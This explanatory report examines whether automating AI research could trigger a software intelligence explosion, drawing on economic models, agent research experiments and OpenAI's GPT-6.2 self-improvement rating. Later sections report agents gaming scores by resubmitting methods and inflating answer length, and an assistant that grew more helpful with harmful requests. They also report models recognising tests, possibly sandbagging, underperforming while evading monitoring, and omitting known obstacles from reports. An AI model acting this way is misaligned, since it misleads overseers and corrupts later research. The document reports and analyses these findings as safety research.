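Both estimates describe a mixed staff of people and AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens after AI has replaced the human researchers. Doubling software efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Research effort rises in proportion to *A*, so the last two terms of the economists' product multiply to 1, leaving only the return to research, which Forethought calls *r*.

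They compare the rate of software progress in several fields with growth in the number of human researchers, and conclude that progress has probably outpaced research effort. That would put *r* above 1 and make the acceleration self-sustaining. The economists' value is exactly 1, so the two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since one group is asking about companies today and the other about companies with no human researchers.

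The data can't show whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give estimates for three areas of AI, and these fall on both sides of 1. Two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, have since concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, as Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). But *r* already takes that difficulty into account, so it could be above 1 even if they are right.

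The exact value of *r* matters less if replacing the researchers immediately makes progress much faster. A later Forethought study, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treats this initial speed-up as a separate quantity from *r*. Suppose the speed-up is tenfold, twice as many researchers find improvements twice as fast, and *r* is only 0.8. Progress then slows by 16 per cent each time *A* doubles, but *A* must rise 10,000-fold before progress returns to the old pace. In the first year, *A* would still rise almost 200-fold, which would have taken nearly five years at the old pace. People might well call that an intelligence explosion, even though it fails the economists' test.

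Naam disputes how much extra AI researchers would contribute. He says that in Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers. He also says that in a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubling research labour makes improvements come 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues write in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of that paper, that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks.

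Naam replies that in experiments with large teams of AI agents, doubling the team raises the difficulty of the problems it can solve by at most a fixed amount, and often less. If research output behaved like that, progress would fizzle out even with a billion agents. But much AI research consists of trying many separate ideas, and Naam says that output from independent jobs can rise in proportion to the number of agents. His evidence therefore counts more against sudden conceptual breakthroughs than against steady, smaller improvements.

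### Computing power as a bottleneck

A company can copy an AI researcher in moments, but it needs more chips for the copies to run more experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training of its products. If a million AI researchers share the same chips, most of them may spend their time waiting to run experiments.

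The main question is whether more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*. When it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. When it is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is 0.5, and labour and compute start with equal weight in research, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double a company's research output unless it bought more chips.

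Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the way AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. They got two sharply different answers:

- When they counted all experiment compute alike, the elasticity came out at about 2.6, so researchers could largely replace it.
- When they allowed for the rising cost of experiments at the scale of the largest models, it came out close to zero, so extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more chips.

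The right answer depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If ideas that work in small models usually work in large ones, researchers can test thousands of them with little compute. If many ideas have to be tried at full scale, research needs more compute as models grow. The economists call the result inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, although that would be expensive. A company could more cheaply ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

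#### Algorithms that work only at large scale

Computing power may also limit what a company gains from algorithmic improvements it has already found. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on growth in computing power.

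In the usual model, capability is algorithm quality *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. If *T* is stuck at 10 and *A* rises from 10 to 1,000, capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Suppose instead, as an extreme case, that a company can use *A* only up to the level of *T*, so that capability is the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. Capability then stays at 100 however much automated researchers improve the algorithms, because nobody has enough chips to use the improvements.

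The economists accept that Gundlach and colleagues have disproved the usual model, but they offer another explanation. Companies expected ever more computing power, so they looked for algorithms that suit large models and had little reason to look for ones that make the most of small models. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for the second kind, as academic laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Nobody knows how much they would find, because the leading companies have never had to try.

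#### Making AI researchers cheaper to run

Improvements in *inference*, running a finished model, could partly compensate for scarce chips. If researchers reduce the computation a model needs to run, the same chips can support more copies of it, and some of those copies can look for further reductions. The economists treat this as an additional loop, which could take the total above the threshold even if the main loop alone fell short.

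AI's ability to sustain its own progress seems weak so far. METR paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. More copies of today's agents would probably stop finding improvements too.

Growth in computing power also makes it hard to tell whether an observed acceleration is self-sustaining. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), when METR reported a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, some critics replied that the company's spending on compute was growing even faster.

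### Growth spurts and narrow gains

A loop can pass the threshold and later drop below it. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient removes almost half the total computation, so overall efficiency nearly doubles. After that, improving the same process further adds almost nothing until someone improves the other one. The economists call this a growth spurt and think AI progress is likely to have several.

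They expect AI to help most where results take little time and computing power to check. Researchers can time a program to see whether a change made it faster, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new neural network design is better.

The same difference may exist between *narrow* capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, and *broad* capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at optimising code while progressing slowly at jobs where success is harder to define. A company's algorithms might improve very quickly without giving it many new products to sell.

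Data is one reason to expect such a split. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI can write many mathematics problems, keep the ones whose answers check out and train the next model on them. It can also practise in simulated environments, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Work without a clear test of success doesn't generate training data so easily, so AI would probably need new methods to learn more from each of the few examples available.

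Researchers disagree about how serious this limit is for the main loop. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. Filtering brings only a one-off gain, but AI could help produce the practice environments that now matter more. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, data needn't become a bottleneck.

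The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is on the easy side of the divide. In a passage Smith quotes, he compares it to the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, where persistence and wide knowledge turn up many overlooked results. He expects one automated researcher to do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human, since it thinks about ten times faster and never stops. The comparison with mathematics holds best for tasks such as speeding up code. A computer can check a proof quickly, but testing a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the test.

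Narrow progress could still spread. An AI trying to improve a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, which would help with almost every kind of work. So far, the effect on the wider economy has been small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The effect may grow quickly in some parts of the economy, because, as Smith points out, businesses often ignore a technology until it is good enough to be worth buying and then adopt it fast.

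### The slower loop through revenue and chips

The assumption of fixed computing power is artificial, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI again. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* illustrates the incentive with a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run. If the chip could do the work of a human professional, it might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and investors would put trillions of dollars into making more chips. The article describes the evidence for this loop as stronger than the evidence for the software loop.

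To measure the combined effect of several feedback loops, the economists use a method from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026). For each accumulating input, such as algorithms, data or chips, they ask how much a 1 per cent increase would raise the yearly additions to every input, including itself. They arrange the answers in a matrix and calculate its *dominant eigenvalue*, which measures the strength of all the feedback combined. The acceleration sustains itself if this number exceeds 1. Suppose a 1 per cent increase in either of two inputs raises its own yearly additions by 0.7 per cent and the other's by 0.4 per cent. Neither input could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can, because the eigenvalue is 1.1.

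This makes the economists' negative result look less secure over a longer period. On their figures, the software loop supplies about 0.6 of the 1 required. Their formula for the combined loops implies that spending on training compute could supply the rest if each ECI point raised a company's budget by 6 or 7 per cent. That seems a small increase for companies whose revenue has been roughly tripling every year, but nobody has measured how much of that growth comes from better models, and investors betting on future revenue still provide most of the money for chips.

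The loop is slower than the software one because a company has to win customers, order chips and wait for someone to build data centres and power stations. The size of the economy also limits it. If spending on AI tripled every year from 1 per cent of world output, it would exceed world output in just over four years. For spending to keep tripling, AI would have to make the economy grow enormously faster, and the executives' forecast of 1.4 per cent over three years is far below what that would require.

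Political resistance could stop the growth earlier. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion of planned investment.

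## Experiments that ask AI agents to do original research

The economists' estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend heavily on what staff say about their own productivity. A more direct test is to give an AI agent a research problem and judge its work. An agent is a model that can run programs, search the web and work for days without help.

### Two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers, after spending months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

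One question was whether a language model's "personas", its stable habits of behaviour, can be separated into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when changes in tabular data make a model's predictions less accurate, but not when the changes are harmless.

Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of API credit to run the model, GPU time and web access. The team added the sixth day because both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer rejected.

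The human reviewers rejected both final papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6. Beforehand, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak accept or better, and their median estimate was 30 per cent.

The agents handled the engineering much better than the reviewers had expected. They ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except a bug in the software that ran them. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. Of the eleven reviewers who answered a question about this, nine had thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early ideas.

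Both agents stopped exploring early when those ideas ran into difficulty. The persona agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours. It had some positive results from a quick test of the first method and ignored the other two. The alarm agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small or artificial datasets. It had more than a hundred hours left, but it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

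The agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments or start again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools. Both agents finished with more than half of their API credit unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

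To check whether the model or its software caused the first agent's failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied mainly on artificial shifts. But it made no novel contribution either, so the failures probably aren't limited to one model.

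### How much two papers can prove

Two failures are weak statistical evidence. An agent that could answer 30 per cent of such questions would fail both about half the time. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, two failures out of two rule out only success rates above about 78 per cent.

The logs are better evidence than the count, because they show similar mistakes in separate runs, and neither paper came close to acceptance. Reading logs takes judgement, though. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or stuck to an early conclusion. The instructions also required agents to write a paper and gave them no way to report that they couldn't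 answer their question, which may have encouraged the negative results.

It's also unclear how much AI progress depends on this kind of work. If companies can improve their models mostly by optimising what they can already measure, agents could speed up AI research a great deal without writing a good NeurIPS paper.

### Agents with a score to improve

The same model, Opus 4.8, did far better when it had a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used it to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, such as deception, flattery and revealing private information.

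For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour on one GPU and receive a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could then see what the other agents had tried and improve on it. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the researchers had hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

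Chen and colleagues also gave seven of the ten problems to 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

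Agents that started from a human idea did about as well on these problems as agents that chose their own direction. But people had already contributed something more important than those ideas by choosing the benchmarks.

Another trial looks more like recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and tested more than fifty solutions in about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. But the audit covered only the ten problems that Sonnet was trying to fix, and the early version had already received some relevant training.

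### Training a whole assistant

Post-training turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, and it is a broader job. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to ten AI models. Each started from the same NVIDIA base model and chose its own data and methods, with six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of API credit. The baseline was NVIDIA's own assistant, made from the same base model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

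All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's assistant across twelve benchmarks. The others closed between 32 and 57 per cent. In blind comparisons, people rated NVIDIA's assistant 21 points higher than Astra's, which means they would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. After an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, the two were level.

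The agents mostly followed published recipes, used public data, and spent much of their time dealing with memory errors, full disks and queues for GPUs. Some, like the NeurIPS agents, struggled to judge when their work was good enough. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its assistant scored 59 out of 60 on a test Gemini had written. People still preferred that assistant to two whose trainers had used about 1,000 GPU-hours each, so extra computing power did not make up for poor choices about what to try.

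In a second stage, the agents received people's votes on their assistants and three more days to work on them. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted ratings, but the median gain on benchmarks was only 2 per cent of the original gap. Several agents noticed that voters liked longer answers. The median length of the most improved assistant's answers rose from 61 tokens to 508. Another assistant became more popular while giving much more help with harmful requests, which the instructions hadn't mentioned.

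Huang and colleagues ran each agent only once, so the experiment shows that agents can do this work but not how reliably they do it. The agents also trained a smaller model rather than improving themselves, so the experiment didn't demonstrate recursive self-improvement.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Researchers use the term *research taste* for judgement about which problems are worth solving, what to try and what to conclude from the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this judgement after the problem has been chosen. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a second AI writes the code and reports the results, so the model's programming skill has little effect on its score.

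The experiment had eight tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model, each with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two attempting each task, and the best human attempt served as the baseline. If a model needs 10 GPU-hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, its *compute multiplier* is 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 4.8, the model used for the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84, so newer models might also do better on those papers' questions.

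The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results, however much computing power they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating. The speed at which models reach an expert's result is improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

To see whether the models were having new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. Most submissions tuned a known method or combined several. Some changed a component, but none contained a newly invented one. The human experts' submissions didn't contain any inventions either. Forty GPU-hours of work on a set problem may not require invention, and if so, the test can't show whether AI is worse than people at inventing.

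Experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The two NeurIPS agents similarly drew large conclusions from small tests.

Judging an idea before seeing any results seems to be harder. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose experiments based on seven recent papers and to rank their proposals. Another AI then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' top-ranked experiments did better than a random pick, but there was no clear evidence that they did better than the ones the models had written down first.

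Models progressed much more slowly when Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of experiments in advance than they did in *TasteVal*. This may be because the models in *TasteVal* could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. In predicting scores, models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of assuming that nothing will change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90 per cent of it in 2030.

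There is even less evidence on how well models choose between research projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. But nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the models may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the researchers.

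### Why a score makes such a difference

Opus 4.8 failed at the two NeurIPS questions and succeeded at reducing misbehaviour in small models, so the difference must lie largely in the task. In the misbehaviour experiment, a bad idea took half an hour of training to test and received a low score. An agent could make progress even if most of its ideas were bad, as long as it kept the best method so far. The NeurIPS agents received criticism in words, from which they could learn that their papers were weak, but they still had to decide which objections mattered and whether to abandon the whole approach.

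Jaffe and Sherburn tested this more directly by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts could see the scores as they worked. Both models still kept about half of their multipliers, perhaps because they nearly always built a substitute test.

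Mathematics has the most reliable check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026. For any that come with a formal proof, people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem. A mathematician has to read the rest line by line, and neither kind of check measures whether a theorem was worth proving.

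AI research rarely has a check that good, because a benchmark measures only part of what people want from a model. In *RSI Arena*, the assistant trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7 on a mathematics competition, against 21.7 for NVIDIA's, but came eighth out of ten in the human ratings. It had learned to reason for so long that it sometimes ran out of space before answering. An automated researcher that optimised only the mathematics score would have counted this assistant as a success.

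Agents can also cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection.

### What AI could take over

On this evidence, agents can do most of the engineering in small AI experiments. Given a problem and a reliable way to score the results, they can tune and combine known methods at least as well as experts. They can also post-train a model into a useful assistant, though usually not as good as the ones companies' own teams make.

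The tests don't settle whether agents can choose worthwhile problems or recognise when to abandon a line of research. The two rejected papers suggest that agents couldn't in mid-2026, but two papers are too few to show how often they would fail. The tests also leave open whether agents are capable of invention. Most of the experiments used one GPU at a time and gave results within hours, so they don't show whether agents can do research at the scale of the largest models.

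Tuning and combining might still be enough to sustain a feedback loop. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the economists' model from the previous section. The compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes experiments about 15 per cent more productive per point. If AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers, software progress would sustain itself under most of the economists' estimates of how much research speeds up when researchers get better.

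The result is much weaker if people still do some of the research. If a third of research spending went to them, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the economists' range, and nowhere in that range if experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. The calculation also assumes that judgement improves as quickly in the largest experiments as on one GPU. And a company could do without human researchers only if AI could also choose the problems, which *TasteVal* didn't test.

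## OpenAI's finding that a model reached its self-improvement threshold

The leading AI companies also test whether their models can do AI research, partly for safety reasons. Each publishes a policy in which it promises stronger precautions when a model reaches certain levels of capability, and some of these levels concern research that produces better AI. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it was releasing to the public, had reached one of its levels for such research.

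### Where the companies draw the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had gained a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. The evidence for this could be either an agent that outperforms human research scientists or an advance as large as the one between OpenAI's models o1 and o3, made in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace continuing for several months.

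Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The threshold is now systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI. Anthropic considers it plausible that systems could do this as soon as early 2027, according to an essay by therandomarchivist in the newsletter *2027*. The 2025 version of the policy defined the acceleration as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

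Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 treats acceleration and automation as separate levels. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use in AI development has substantially sped up progress compared with the past. It reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same total cost.

| Level | What would count as proof | What the proof would leave open |
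|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Researchers gain as much as they would from a skilled engineer each | Whether the model can work without supervision |
| OpenAI, Critical | An agent better than human research scientists, or five times the 2024 pace for months | On the second test, how much of the pace comes from extra chips and staff |
| Anthropic | AI automates or dramatically accelerates a top team's work | How much acceleration is dramatic |
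| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress speeds up substantially, and AI is the reason | Whether people still do most of the research |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI does a whole team's work at a similar cost | Whether each gain speeds up the next |

Google DeepMind's automation level is almost the same as R&D automatability. None of the levels requires self-sustaining acceleration. Even a fivefold increase in pace could depend on a company buying more chips every year.

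Levels that depend on pace also need careful measurement. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, told investors in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models, as therandomarchivist reports. The acceleration level describes this kind of effect, but to show that it had reached the level, Google would have to compare the new pace with the old one and work out how much of the difference AI caused.

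OpenAI's High level is much easier to reach than the economists' condition for a self-sustaining loop. If giving every researcher an engineer doubled the company's output, and that doubling took place over the 16 points of capability that the economists studied, output would rise by about 4 per cent a point. The economists estimate that the loop requires 15 per cent a point. A good assistant might more than double a researcher's output, but the loop would have required a far larger gain over those 16 points.

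### The rating and the tests behind it

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch on 17 November, covers two models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work. OpenAI rated Astra High on self-improvement and Sol below High. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached High.

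OpenAI calls Astra its first "externally released" model at this level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model got there sooner. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists five tests from the card:

- **Internal Research Debugging:** the model reads the code and logs of failed OpenAI experiments and has to identify what went wrong.
- **KernelGen 1P:** it writes a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference program, with the same output.
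- **NanoGPT:** it tries to reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** it gives an already trained model further training to improve it at a particular task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** it trains a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the predictions against reference solutions.

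These tasks are well specified, and agents had already done well on such tasks in the previous section's experiments. None requires a model to choose a research problem or decide that a whole approach has failed, which the agents writing NeurIPS papers did badly. The debugging test is closest to a researcher's daily work because it uses real failures, but someone has already found the cause of each one.

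The tests can't establish High by themselves, since OpenAI defines that level by how much a model helps its staff. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model. That seems right, but the rating then depends partly on OpenAI's judgement, which outsiders can't easily check.

The tests have also changed. OpenAI used four for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-6.2. Only MLE-Bench was used for both models, and it was revised for GPT-6.2. This makes it hard to tell from the ratings how fast the models have improved at AI research.

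There is even less evidence about the Critical level. OpenAI's card has separate sections on tests for Critical in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement it has one section on tests for High and another on "additional informational assessments". A model could get perfect scores on all five tests above without showing that it could run a research programme, so Astra's scores are of little use in judging how far it is from Critical.

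GPT-6.2 Astra might also be more capable than its scores suggest. OpenAI found that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did. thezvi suspects that it held back on some of the biology tests, where OpenAI found little progress but one outside evaluator found large improvements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. None of this shows that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on the self-improvement tests.

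### What Astra's faster training run can show

The most striking result is from the NanoGPT test. therandomarchivist reports that in short experiments on an H100, a common AI chip, Astra reduced the training time by an average of 42.87 per cent and Sol by 14.59 per cent. Astra's version therefore trained about 1.75 times as fast as the original, and Sol's about 1.17 times as fast.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated that training algorithms for small models improve about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 1.75-fold gain would take people about 17 months. If the same saving applied to all of OpenAI's experiments, the company could run 75 per cent more of them on the same chips.

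But how impressive the saving is depends on the program Astra started from. Since 2024, people have competed in public to train a small model of this kind as fast as possible, and their improvements have cut the time more than tenfold. Agents in other experiments mostly combined known methods, and Astra may have done the same with improvements from that contest. That would be useful engineering, but it wouldn't show that Astra could find the next improvement once it had used all the published ones.

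A saving on a small model may also disappear on a large one. Some changes help only because a small model uses a chip inefficiently, and others make large training runs unstable. To find out whether the savings last, OpenAI would have to try Astra's changes at larger scales, which takes far more computing power than the original test.

A self-improvement loop would also require Astra or its successor to start from the improved program and find another saving, then another. When METR had agents work on a similar problem, they soon stopped making much progress. A series of tests, each starting from the best program so far, would reveal more about self-improvement than a single average.

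The gap between Astra and Sol may matter more than Astra's own score. thezvi notes that they are very close on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sol also comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Yet Astra saved almost three times as much training time as Sol. This fits the economists' idea that the narrow abilities that improve algorithms can advance faster than broader ones. It also weakens their calculation, which uses the index to predict how much a better model speeds up research, because two models with nearly the same score may differ a great deal in how much they help.

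OpenAI has stronger evidence from work on real products. It reports that its models improved the design of a leading AMD graphics chip, which engineers had already heavily optimised, by up to 14 per cent. It describes this as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, or at least 2.4 times the usual pace. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it sent for manufacturing. The models also reduced the area of the main circuits in OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, by 10 to 13 per cent, and the finished chip worked.

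A weak baseline does not explain those gains. But circuit design is unusually easy to check, because software can verify that a rewritten circuit does the same thing as the old one. Factories must then make the chips, which slows this part of the loop.

### The automated research intern

Two months before the rating, OpenAI said it had reached another goal, an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and still set the research priorities. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said GPT-6 Astra was the intern he had wanted.

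By August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every day that a person worked, therandomarchivist reports. An agent's workday measures how long it ran, which may include time spent repeating a mistake or waiting for an experiment to finish, so the figure doesn't mean that agents did three-quarters of the research.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) also reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Since that figure leaves out failed tasks, the share of all attempted tasks that succeeded without help must be even further below half.

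How much this matters depends on how long researchers spent helping the agents. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent that then does eight hours of work, the agent has saved nearly the whole day. An organisation using such agents could do research much faster and still fail every test of full automation. If the researcher spends three hours working out what the agent did, the gain is much smaller. The share of tasks that needed an intervention doesn't distinguish between these cases.

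### Whether the agents became more reliable during 2026

Naam reads OpenAI's data as evidence that progress on real research is much slower than benchmarks suggest. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. Results in July were similar to the average for the whole period, so he sees no sign that reliability was rising.

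Benchmark results suggested that models could handle much longer tasks. METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80 per cent of coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam calculates from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the Epoch index that the model should manage tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as those in OpenAI's records. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but doubts that this explains so large a gap.

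A benchmark score is a poor guide to how long an agent can work alone inside a company. Benchmark tasks have to be clear enough to grade, while real tasks depend on poorly documented code and incomplete instructions.

His evidence that reliability stayed flat is weaker. He compares one month with an average that includes it, which could hide a modest rise. A bigger problem is that researchers probably give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in January researchers gave agents only routine tasks and the agents succeeded at 86 per cent. By July, the agents succeed at 95 per cent of routine tasks, but 36 per cent of their tasks are now harder ones, and they succeed at 70 per cent of those. The overall rate is still 86 per cent, even though the agents have become better at the old tasks and useful for new ones.

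Grouping tasks by how long a person would need doesn't remove this problem, because some 15-minute tasks are much harder than others. OpenAI could resolve this by giving each new model the same set of old tasks. Its records also cover only January to July, before GPT-6 Astra was released in September, so they can't show how reliable that model or GPT-6.2 Astra is.

### How far High is from full automation

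The High threshold describes a good assistant, but full automation requires a system that can work without the person it assists, which demands far greater reliability on long projects. A 40-hour week contains 160 steps of 15 minutes. If one failed step ruined the whole week's work, an agent could fail only about one step in 700 and still complete four weeks out of five. At OpenAI's 86 per cent success rate, it fails about one in seven. The real requirement is less strict because agents can notice and correct some of their own mistakes.

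OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the other new model were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A supervisor who reads that an experiment succeeded may not learn that the agent skipped the part it couldn't do. In a fully automated laboratory, the next agent would build on that result. OpenAI lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt later research, along with altered evaluation code and unsuitable training data.

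Full automation also requires the judgement to set research priorities, a task that OpenAI's definition of the intern leaves to people. Neither the five tests nor the agents' running time measures this judgement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, sixteen months after it rated Astra High, but the published results don't show whether the company is on course to meet that date.

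## METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic

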